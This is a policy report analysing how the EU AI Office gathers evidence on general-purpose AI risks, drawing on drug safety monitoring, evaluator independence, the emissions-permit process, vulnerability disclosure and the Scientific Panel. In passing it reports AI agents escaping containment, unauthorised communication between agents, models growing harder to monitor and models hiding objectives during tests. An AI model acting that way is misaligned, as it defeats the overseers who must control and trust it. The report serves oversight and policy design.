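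PRAC moves much faster in an emergency. On 7 March 2021, Austria suspended a batch of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after two recently vaccinated people developed clotting problems and one of them died. PRAC held an extraordinary meeting and reported on 18 March. By then, about 20 million people in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine, and clots in general were no more common among them than usual.

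The EMA did receive more reports than expected of one rare type of clot, in the veins that drain the brain. Among people under 50, it would have expected about 1.35 cases within 14 days of vaccination, and it had received reports of 12. On 7 April, a month after Austria's decision, PRAC concluded that unusual clots with low blood platelets should be listed as a very rare side effect.

The calculation depended on knowing how many people had been vaccinated. In simplified form, the expected number of cases is

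$$E = N \times r \times t$$

where *N* is the number of people exposed, *r* is the usual rate of the illness and *t* is the length of time in which analysts look for cases. If ten times as many people under 50 had received the vaccine, the EMA would have expected 13.5 cases, and 12 would have looked entirely normal. PRAC also had to look at the right category, because the rare clots were invisible in the total for all clots.

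### What AI supervision lacks

The AI Office has none of these figures. It received a report about the Hugging Face breach and another about the German wiki, but it can't tell from them whether such behaviour occurs once in a thousand agent runs or once in a billion. There is also no usual rate to compare with, as there is for blood clots. Even METR's dozens of cases, spread across all the major companies, show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

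Vaccine regulators can also receive reports of clots from thousands of doctors who have no stake in the vaccine and see the patients directly. When an AI model is being tested internally, the only witnesses are usually employees of the company that would face the fine. Hugging Face could report an intrusion because it was the victim, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. A vaccine also stays much the same from one dose to the next, but developers replace or modify their models every few months, so evidence about one version may have little bearing on the next.

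PRAC found its signal only after people had died. Drug safety monitoring can catch a harm while the number of victims is small because side effects appear in patients one at a time. An AI failure might do most of its damage in a single event. To get a comparable warning, the AI Office would have to count near misses, such as an agent that gets onto the internet and does nothing harmful there. The Act defines a serious incident by its harmful result, so what the OpenAI team saw in May would probably not have qualified.

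Developers could supply much of the missing information. They keep more detailed records of what their agents do than any hospital keeps about its patients, and they know how many runs they have started. After the breach, OpenAI searched its records and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent during a training run. A regulator that received such rates every month might have seen a signal in June. As a first step, companies could adopt METR's proposal to log these incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones.

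However, OpenAI improved its monitoring tools for the review once it knew what behaviour to look for, and the tools it had in June would have caught less. These searches also rely on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. If newer models are becoming harder to monitor, as the reports behind the Commission's November questions suggest, regulators will learn less from the records just as they begin to ask for them.

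## Whose evidence should count, and how outsiders can supply it

Eder and colleagues would let anyone submit evidence to the AI Office, and their proposal relies heavily on academics and civil society groups. A regulator that follows industry practice would listen mainly to developers, while supporters of formal revision would hear from everyone when a text comes up for review. At present, a developer's employees and business customers have a formal way to report that it has broken its duties, but academics and civil society groups don't.

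### The routes into the AI Office

| Route | Who may use it | Protection | Must the AI Office answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 89 | Companies that build AI systems on another developer's model | Confidential handling, but no anonymity | Only if the complaint is ineligible or outside its remit |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation, but not about the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | Confidential handling, but no anonymity | Only if the complaint is outside its remit |
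| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | Anonymity and, for some, legal protection against retaliation | Yes, normally within three months |
| Advisory Forum | Its 174 members | None specific | No |
| External evaluation under the Code | Evaluators whom a signatory selects | The signatory's promise not to retaliate | No |
| Workshops and calls | Applicants whom the Office selects | None specific | No |

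An academic who finds a fault in a developer's risk testing can't report it through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. The tool is open to everyone, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for general-purpose models. It does cover finished AI systems that the Office supervises itself, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model.

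Complaints about those tests must come from a "downstream provider", a company that builds an AI system on a model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to show that it qualifies, give reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. A research group could perhaps qualify by releasing a small application built on the model, though that would be an odd requirement for making a complaint.

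The companies that do qualify may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the developer can see the file when it defends itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for investigations, treats anyone who volunteers documents as agreeing to this access, although the Commission can redact business secrets. The complainant's one right in return is to be heard before the Commission closes any formal proceedings that the complaint led to.

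Employees have better protection. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI companies, advised the EU AI Office on the channel's policies. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three staff members receive all the reports, and that the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in some cases. Whistleblowers need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that what they report is true.

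*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, published by eucrim, explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, notes that this applies only if EU law governs their working relationship with the company. An engineer in California can use the Commission's whistleblower tool but doesn't get this protection. AIWI suggests that US securities law may help if the information shows that the company misled its shareholders. Many of the people who could have reported something like OpenAI's containment failure work in the United States and would have to rely mostly on confidentiality, which offers little protection if only a dozen colleagues knew about the problem.

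The Advisory Forum gives civil society a seat but little control over the agenda. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members elected two co-chairs on 16 November 2026, one from the digital-rights group CDT Europe and one from the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata. The AI Office then presented topics on which it wanted advice, and members discussed either AI agents or AI companions. Under Article 67 of the Act, the Forum prepares opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, so a member who notices a gap must persuade one of them to request an opinion on it.

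Specialists have more influence through workshops. The Network of Evaluators grew out of a December 2024 workshop attended by more than 70 organisations, according to the European Commission. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that members reviewed outside assessments of models at a second workshop in spring 2025, to inform EU rules on evaluations. This is close to the expert scrutiny that Eder and colleagues want. But the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) defines the network's members as those who agreed to join at one of these two workshops, so a laboratory that opened later would not be a member.

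A statistician outside the network who notices that developers' trials are too small can write to the AI Office, but the Office doesn't have to reply. It could fix this with little effort by accepting technical evidence from anyone through a form like the one for downstream complaints and promising a short answer. Article 89 gives only downstream companies the right to complain, but it doesn't stop the Office from reading other people's evidence.

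### Who counts as an independent evaluator

Outsiders can also supply evidence by testing models for developers. At a workshop summarised by Princeton CITP, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the usual practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks.

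A signatory is exempt from using an external evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody adequately qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is enough of a search. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and, if it will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them. These qualifications don't cover who owns or pays the evaluator, a question the AI Office took up at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts had nine days to apply, the Office chose 20 organisations, and 19 took part. The Office showed participants a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence.

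The Office published its report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Participants broadly liked the proposal but suggested changes, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its answers are its current views and may change.

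Financial independence is difficult because the developer chooses the evaluator and usually has to pay for the work. Banning payment would exclude most of the few organisations that can do it, so scoring independence makes more sense than a simple pass or fail. But if the Office adds that score to the others, a very skilled evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer could outscore a competent one with no ties. A minimum score for independence would prevent that.

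The Commission applies a separate test when it appoints experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. The developer can object to the choice.

### Access, legal risk and secrecy

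Independent evaluators also need enough access to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, and that the Code doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. The Code does state that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. It also mentions access to the model's internal activity and to a version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate", which the developer is the first to judge. In its comments on the draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly warned that restrictions on access affect both the rigour of a test and how far others can trust the result.

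The final version of those rules gives the Commission far more access than the Code gives outsiders. The Commission can demand all the access that the developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. An outside researcher gets this kind of access only by working for the Commission.

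People who test models without an invitation face legal risk. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith or suspend their accounts. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, describes company rules at the time as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers could wait for access programmes that didn't respond, or go ahead and risk losing their accounts.

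The Code has since adopted part of this idea. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional.

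This promise may not cover someone who tests the model through an ordinary account, because it appears in the rules on evaluators to whom the company gives access. It doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, such as Meta, and a researcher may struggle to enforce it in court because the company made it to a regulator. The Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* supports a wider scheme with legal protection for researchers and shared infrastructure for reporting flaws. The institute had already sought similar protection for people who study social media platforms.

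Trade secrets are an easier obstacle to handle because the Commission has procedures for them. During proceedings, only named outside lawyers and experts may see a complete file, not the developer's own staff. This restriction can protect researchers as well as companies, for instance by keeping a university's unpublished test questions out of the next model's training data.

Findings that are too dangerous to publish are harder to deal with. The Code allows a longer delay if disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk, but the company invokes this exception itself, and it benefits from silence. The AI Office or a national AI security institute would be a better judge of whether the exception applies.

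### How much proof to require

A developer can respond to an outside finding by telling the regulator that one study proves little. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulators who insist on strong evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks, because the available evidence is incomplete in predictable ways. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Subtle harms are harder to measure than obvious ones, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for instance, launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Companies that face regulation also fund or produce much of the research.

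Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls when they come from a regulated company. It is weaker evidence about how much proof a regulator should want, because it leaves out any warnings that further study dispelled.

Regulators have a statistical reason to wait until others have reproduced a finding. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 safety measures, of which 100 work, and test each one in a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. Of the measures that pass, 80 will work and 45 won't, so only 64% of the apparent successes are real. If a second team repeats all 125 successful studies, about 64 measures that work and two that don't will pass again, and 97% of the remaining successes will be real. Replication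 removes nearly all the false positives, but it also rejects another 16 measures that work.

Real fields can do worse than this. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. A regulator that had turned each original finding into a duty would have imposed many useless duties. Peer review before action is justified for a similar reason, although reviewers usually don't rerun the experiment.

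Replication also requires access to the version of the model that the first team tested. If outsiders can't obtain it, or the developer has already replaced it, nobody can repeat the study. A strict rule requiring replication would then let a company block a finding by refusing access. The AI Office could avoid this by repeating important tests itself, or by provisionally accepting the original result when the developer won't let anyone check it.

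The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues mainly want what they call process regulation, or rules on how developers work, starting with rules that produce more information. Their opponents include Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before legislators adopt "highly committal policy". Both could accept a standard of proof that rises with the burden the response places on developers. One credible study should be enough for the AI Office to question a developer. Before requiring every developer to adopt an expensive test, the Office should normally want an independent replication. Under the precautionary principle, it could accept weaker evidence where the possible harm is grave.

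### What testing a model's behaviour cannot establish

More studies may not help with some claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and argue that many call for evidence that current tests can't supply. A behavioural test records how a model responds to an input. It can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals the objective during testing produces the same results as one without it.

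Bayes' rule shows how much this argument depends on how well the model conceals itself:

$$\frac{P(H\mid C)}{P(\text{not }H\mid C)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(C\mid H)}{P(C\mid \text{not }H)}$$

Here *H* means that the model has a hidden objective and *C* means that it passes every test. Assume that a model without a hidden objective always passes, and that the initial probability of a hidden objective is 1%. If a model with a hidden objective recognises every test, it always passes too, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 1% after any number of tests. If it instead has a 1% chance of failing each test, independently of the others, it has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. Passing all 300 would then reduce the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.05%.

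Behavioural tests can therefore catch a model that sometimes slips up but not one that never does, and a regulator can't learn from the tests alone which kind it has. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias. For hidden objectives, they want developers to add evidence from inside the model, for example from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, more than 99% of the flagged responses would be false alarms.

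Seth and Sankarapu also overstate what EU law requires. They checked only four of the 21 texts directly. One was Article 55, which does not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. But a signatory of the Code must conclude that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable, and it can't conclude that from clean test results alone.

Whose evidence the AI Office needs depends on the claim. An academic with an ordinary account can refute a developer's claim that its model won't help with a cyberattack, because one clear demonstration is enough. But confirming that the model has no hidden objective requires internal evidence, which only the developer or someone with similar access can produce.

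### How the EU identifies the "best available techniques"

Under EU rules on industrial pollution, regulators, companies and campaigners have to work from the same data. The Industrial Emissions Directive sets a standard of "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and "techniques" include how a company designs, runs and maintains a plant as well as the equipment it installs. A Commission bureau in Seville organises the work, so people call it the Seville process.

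For each industry, the bureau sets up a technical working group of member-state officials, industry representatives and environmental groups. The group first agrees which pollutants and processes matter. Plant operators then fill in detailed questionnaires about their emissions, equipment and operating conditions, and national authorities check the answers. The bureau compares the plants, identifies the techniques that the cleaner ones use, and considers costs and side effects, such as whether reducing one pollutant increases another.

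The bureau then drafts conclusions, and the group comments on them and negotiates a final text. Members who disagree can have a "split view" recorded if they support it with sound technical or economic reasons. A wider forum representing the same interests gives its opinion, member states vote, and the Commission adopts the conclusions as a binding decision. Authorities then have four years to update permits and make sure plants comply.

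The most important conclusions are ranges of emissions that plants can achieve with the best techniques. A simplified example shows how the choice of plants affects a range. Eight power stations report their average emissions of nitrogen oxides, in milligrams per cubic metre. Five use a catalyst to clean their exhaust gases and report 70, 80, 95, 110 and 140. Three have no catalyst and report 190, 210 and 240. If the group decides that the catalyst is a best available technique, the range is 70 to 140. If the two cleanest stations hadn't taken part and a badly run station with a catalyst had reported 175, the range would be 95 to 175. Authorities normally can't set a permit limit above the top of the range, so the different sample would let every plant pollute up to 25% more. The real process involves more judgement, since no fixed formula produces the range.

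The review for large combustion plants, mostly power stations, shows how long this can take. The working group first met in October 2011 and last met in June 2015. Member states voted in April 2017, the Commission adopted the conclusions that July, and plants had to comply by August 2021, almost ten years after the first meeting. More than a third of the time between the first meeting and adoption came after the group's last meeting. The largest existing plants that burn hard coal had to keep their average yearly emissions of nitrogen oxides to 150 milligrams per cubic metre or less, where the directive had previously allowed 200.

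Industry had an advantage throughout because it ran the plants and supplied most of the data. Greenpeace reported in 2015 that 183 of the working group's 352 members worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups, including some in national delegations. Environmental groups could still check some of industry's claims. Large power stations must measure their main emissions continuously, and public registers list what each station releases every year, but outsiders have no comparable figures for AI models.

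The conclusions had passed with the support of countries representing just over the required 65% of the EU's population. Poland, which relied heavily on coal, challenged them in court. In January 2021 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had used the wrong voting rules, not because of a fault in the data. The judges kept it in force for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt a replacement, which it did that November. Coal companies and associations also sued, but the court dismissed their case as inadmissible, so even a formal act doesn't guarantee companies a hearing.

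The AI Office could use similar questionnaires without adopting the same timetable. If every developer reported its trial sizes, error rates and methods in the same format, outside experts could compare them, as the working group compares power stations. Confidentiality would be harder to preserve, because with only 5 to 15 developers, readers could easily guess who "company 4" was. The EU's 2024 revision of the emissions directive allows officials and environmental groups to see companies' confidential data if they sign a non-disclosure agreement, but doesn't allow competing companies to see it. Academics and civil society groups could review AI developers' data on the same terms.

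### Private reports with a public deadline

Software companies routinely receive evidence of security flaws from outsiders through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the company that makes the product. If the company doesn't respond or the flaw affects several companies, a public coordinator can step in. The company confirms the flaw and prepares a fix. The researcher publishes the details once users can protect themselves or an agreed deadline passes.

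The deadline gives the company a reason to act. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users can install the update. Between 2019 and 2021 the team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day policy, and companies fixed 93% of them. This suggests that companies can usually work under a deadline, though we can't tell from these figures how many flaws they would have fixed without one.

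The researcher needs no particular qualifications, because the company can follow the researcher's instructions and see whether the attack works. Governments have gradually reduced the legal risk to researchers. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. EU law requires each member state to name a coordinator who can mediate between researchers and companies. It also lets people report anonymously.

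Some AI testing already follows a similar pattern. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. But the institute is a government body that tested the model before the public could use it. The Code's limit of 30 business days, about six weeks, gives other evaluators a deadline too. That is shorter than Project Zero's 90 days, and even 90 days may be too short for some AI flaws.

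A software company can often fix a flaw by correcting a few lines of code, but an AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter that attackers can get round. One method of defeating safeguards may also work on several companies' models, so publishing it when the first company has a fix would expose the others. If a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. For such flaws, researchers could announce by the deadline that a problem exists and give the dangerous details only to the AI Office and the affected developers.

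The software model is also narrower in purpose than Eder and colleagues' process, because it gets one flaw fixed in one product without changing what the regulator expects of other companies. It suits a researcher who has found a way round an AI model's safeguards, and the AI Office could accept such reports from anyone whose demonstration works. The calculation about trials with 30 volunteers per group contains nothing dangerous, so its author can publish it immediately. For a contested question, such as whether untrained volunteers are a good guide to real attackers, the AI Office would have to look much more closely at who collected the data, who paid for the study and which results were left out.

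## What the EU's Scientific Panel can and cannot decide

Eder and colleagues propose that the AI Office consult the Scientific Panel on contested questions, such as whether untrained volunteers are a good guide to what real attackers could do. Many of the panel's 60 members are well qualified to answer. But the AI Act gives the panel only an advisory role. The Commission decides who sits on it, which confidential documents members see, which tasks to pay for and whether to act on their advice.

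### Who the members are

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for people with a doctorate or equivalent experience and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas. These range from testing models' capabilities to measuring the computing power that developers use in training. One area covers technical safeguards and "best practices", including internal audits and incident response plans, so the Commission was looking for people who could judge developers' risk management as well as their tests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications closed on 14 September 2025. The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026.

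The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries should have one to three members, if suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers enough areas of expertise.

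Of the 60 people on the European Commission's list, 49 count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum. Every EU country has at least one member, seven countries have three, and Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 members include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and two people each from the United States and the United Kingdom. The quota depends on nationality, not on where people work, so it is less restrictive than it looks. For example, Hjalmar Wijk counts as Swedish, though he has worked at METR in California.

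Most panel members are academics, and many of them know one another's work. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of its affiliates are on the panel. According to the University of Cambridge, one of its research centres has three people on the panel, including the chair, and two other members used to work there. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, but it makes agreement among members weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected experts.

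### Independence and declared interests

During their term, panel members may not work for a supplier of AI models or systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule doesn't exclude former employees, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both worked at OpenAI. It also doesn't clearly cover members whose organisations deal with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

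Applicants must therefore declare their interests. These include paid and unpaid posts, consultancy and research funding over the past five years, including funding for the applicant's institution. Applicants must also declare any current investment of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the panel's work, patents that the work might affect, and relevant interests of their partners, children and parents. The Commission then decides whether any of these amounts to a conflict. It can reject the applicant, or appoint the person but exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes.

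The Commission publishes panel members' declarations with their biographies, but takes steps to keep the declarations out of search results. A member of the public who searches for a panel member's name may therefore not find the declaration, though a company's lawyers will know where to look.

People disagreed about how strict the panel's independence rules should be. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, which would make conflicts of interest impossible to manage. It warned that companies would win court challenges if the panel were not objectively impartial, and cited a recent case about a medicine. Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* accepted that many of the best specialists have had research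 grants or testing contracts from industry. It argued that this need not be a problem if enough members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

Balance across the panel's 60 members is a reasonable goal when the whole panel votes. It gives less protection when three members draft an opinion, which is how the panel normally works. If one of those three recently worked for the developer concerned, the independence of the other 57 members does little to offset that. The Commission should therefore apply a stricter independence test when it chooses members for a particular task than when it appoints them to the panel.

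Some relevant interests are not commercial. Nicolas Moës, the vice-chair, has led The Future Society, one of the two organisations behind Eder and colleagues' proposal to give the panel a larger role. Mantas Mazeika, who works at CAIS, a non-profit that works on AI risk, helped create WMDP, a benchmark that measures whether models could assist malicious users. The declaration form covers non-profit posts and opinions that applicants have publicly defended. Having an opinion is not a conflict of interest, and the panel needs members who have them. But if the AI Office asked whether WMDP was state of the art, somebody other than its creators should draft the answer.

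### What the panel can start

The panel has several formal procedures, and the Commission has the last word in nearly all of them.

| Procedure | Support needed from members | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert about a model | 31 of 60 | The AI Office decides whether to use its powers |
| Request for information from a developer | A rapporteur and 20 of 60 | The AI Office may refuse, with reasons |
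| Hearing with stakeholders | 3 of 60 | The chair may ask the Secretariat to organise it |
| Choice of chair and vice-chair | 31 of 60 | The Commission makes the appointments |
| Rules of procedure | 31 of 60 | They also need the Secretariat's agreement |

The Secretariat, which handles the panel's administration and conflicts of interest, consists of staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

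According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for having systemic risk. The second ground helps the AI Office find models that developers should have reported but did not. An alert must describe the relevant facts, explain the panel's reasons and give a contact at the company.

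The threshold is a majority of all members, not of those who vote. If only 40 take part, 31 of them, more than three-quarters, must be in favour. If the members were spread evenly over the eight areas in the call, each area would have seven or eight people, so an alert about a risk in one area would need at least 23 votes from members who specialise in something else. This makes it hard for a small group to raise an alarm on weak evidence, but it also slows down a small group whose concern is correct.

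The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. After informing the AI Board, it can demand information, evaluate the model or require the developer to act. If it decides to take none of these steps, it closes the alert. The Office can also ask the panel for more information, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until that information arrives.

Article 90 of the AI Act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the scientific panel, so an investigation is not automatic. Recital 163 says alerts can "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, a law firm's online copy).

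The Commission can also use most of those powers without an alert. For example, it can demand documents from a developer. But an alert requires the AI Office to make a decision, so it is most useful when the Office has overlooked a risk or is reluctant to act.

**Requests for information.** The panel can ask the Commission to obtain documents or answers from a developer. Only a rapporteur, the member responsible for a particular task, can make this request, and at least a third of the panel must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot be done without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide once the request is complete. It must give reasons for a refusal and report regularly to the AI Board on how it handles these requests.

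If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the task's two contributors may see it, and the AI Office can refuse even them access if it foresees a security or confidentiality problem. This protects trade secrets, but if the case for an alert rests on confidential documents, up to 57 members may have to vote on evidence they can't read. A summary from the three who can read it may be enough if they agree, but the other members can't check who is right if they disagree.

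Panel members can decide at any time, on their own initiative, to prepare an alert or take up another of the panel's tasks. But they may struggle to get information for this work, because no member can request documents from a developer unless the Commission or the Secretariat, in consultation with the chair, has appointed a rapporteur. Without one, members would have to rely on published research, what they already know and anything they learn at a hearing.

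Panel members who investigate a risk that the AI Office has ignored would also have to work without pay. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the Office has requested, although it can reimburse travel costs for other work. The panel is most valuable as an independent check when it investigates such risks, so the Commission should pay for that work too, perhaps from a fixed annual budget that the chair controls.

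### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

Some of these weaknesses were apparent before the rules became final. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed article-by-article changes to the Commission's draft. The Commission adopted the final version in March 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported significant changes on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency.

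| What the institute wanted | What the final regulation provides |
|---|---|
| A simple majority for alerts | A simple majority of all members |
| A list of technical fields that the panel must cover | General wording, though the later call listed eight areas |
| A new call for applications whenever a dismissed member needs replacing | A reserve list first, and a new call only where necessary |
| Compulsory consultation of civil society, academia and industry | Optional hearings |
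| Minutes and conclusions of hearings within two weeks | A list of participants and the conclusions "without undue delay" |
| Publication of alerts, without naming the model or developer | No such duty |
| A public summary of the AI Office's decision on each alert | No such duty |

The change to the voting threshold most affects how often the panel can act. The draft required a qualified majority for an alert. The institute argued that this threshold was unnecessarily high for a warning that does not automatically lead to any measure, and that it could cause deadlock. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, the panel would have needed 40 votes instead of 31.

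The institute was less successful on transparency. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. It must also publish the panel's rules of procedure and members' CVs. But it doesn't have to publish alerts, and the AI Office doesn't have to explain to the public, or even to the panel, why it closed one. The Office must give the panel its reasons when it refuses a request for information, which is a much less serious step than an alert.

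Publishing an alert at once might draw attackers to a dangerous capability or damage a company over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. Removing the company's name might do little to protect it, because there are so few developers. But these concerns mostly no longer apply once the Office has made its decision. The Commission could then publish a short account, leaving out anything dangerous, so that outsiders could see whether the Office takes the panel's warnings seriously.

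### The panel's first six months

The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October 2026, they held a special meeting with Virkkunen about the summer's loss-of-control incidents. They also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable versions of themselves, and whether newer models are harder to monitor.

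Since the meeting, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

This influence did not depend on an alert or on the formal procedure that needs 20 members' support. The AI Office was already investigating and wanted expert help, and informal advice was probably faster than either procedure. But the public cannot tell which questions came from the panel, whether the Office rejected any others, or whether members with ties to the two companies took part.

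The panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office described its enforcement work and the topics on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited members to suggest others. The members then discussed the scope of their first work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Earlier that month, Uuk reports, the chair and vice-chair had met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum to discuss how the three bodies could work together.

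The Commission had not announced an alert or published an opinion from the panel by early December. There may have been a confidential alert, since the Commission does not have to publish them. If there was one, no further formal action seems to have followed. Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel is therefore still deciding what to work on, and its record so far gives little evidence of how well it can settle a scientific dispute.

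### Whether it could assess the state of the art

Eder and colleagues want the panel to give opinions on whether contested safety measures are state of the art. This isn't among the panel's tasks listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. The nearest task is "contributing to the development of tools and methodologies for evaluating capabilities". The others concern alerts, model classification, templates and support for other authorities.

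However, Article 68 requires the panel to "advise and support" the AI Office "in particular" on the listed tasks, so the list is not exhaustive. One of the listed tasks is also general, which is to support enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models. Advice on whether an evaluation method is state of the art would help the Office enforce Article 55, so the panel very probably has the power to give it.

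The legal basis is clearest for evaluations. If the AI Office wanted to know whether trials with 30 volunteers per group are adequate, it could ask the panel for an opinion as part of its work on evaluation methods. An alert would be the wrong procedure because it concerns the risk from a particular model, and a badly designed trial isn't evidence of such a risk, though it may hide one.

For safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, the panel would have to rely on its general duty to advise. That duty should be enough to support an opinion, since the Code also expects many safeguards to be state of the art, and the Commission recruited members with expertise in them. A developer could object that Article 68 mentions tools for evaluating "capabilities" and not tools for reducing risk, but this objection is weak as long as the panel only advises, because the Office could take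 the same advice from anyone.

The general duty is therefore enough for the panel to help, but the AI Office need not ask for its opinion on a contested measure or reply to one it receives. An academic whose evidence the Office has ignored has no right to take the matter to the panel. Panel members could take it up themselves, but they would not be paid for this work and might not have access to the developers' documents.

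The Commission could fix some of this without changing any law. It could announce that it will normally request an opinion from the panel when experts disagree about a measure that would impose large costs or prevent serious harm. Because the AI Office would have requested the opinion, its authors would receive a fee and the Commission would have to publish it, with limited exceptions. The panel's rules of procedure could require each opinion to include minority views and to separate factual disputes from disputes about how much risk is tolerable.

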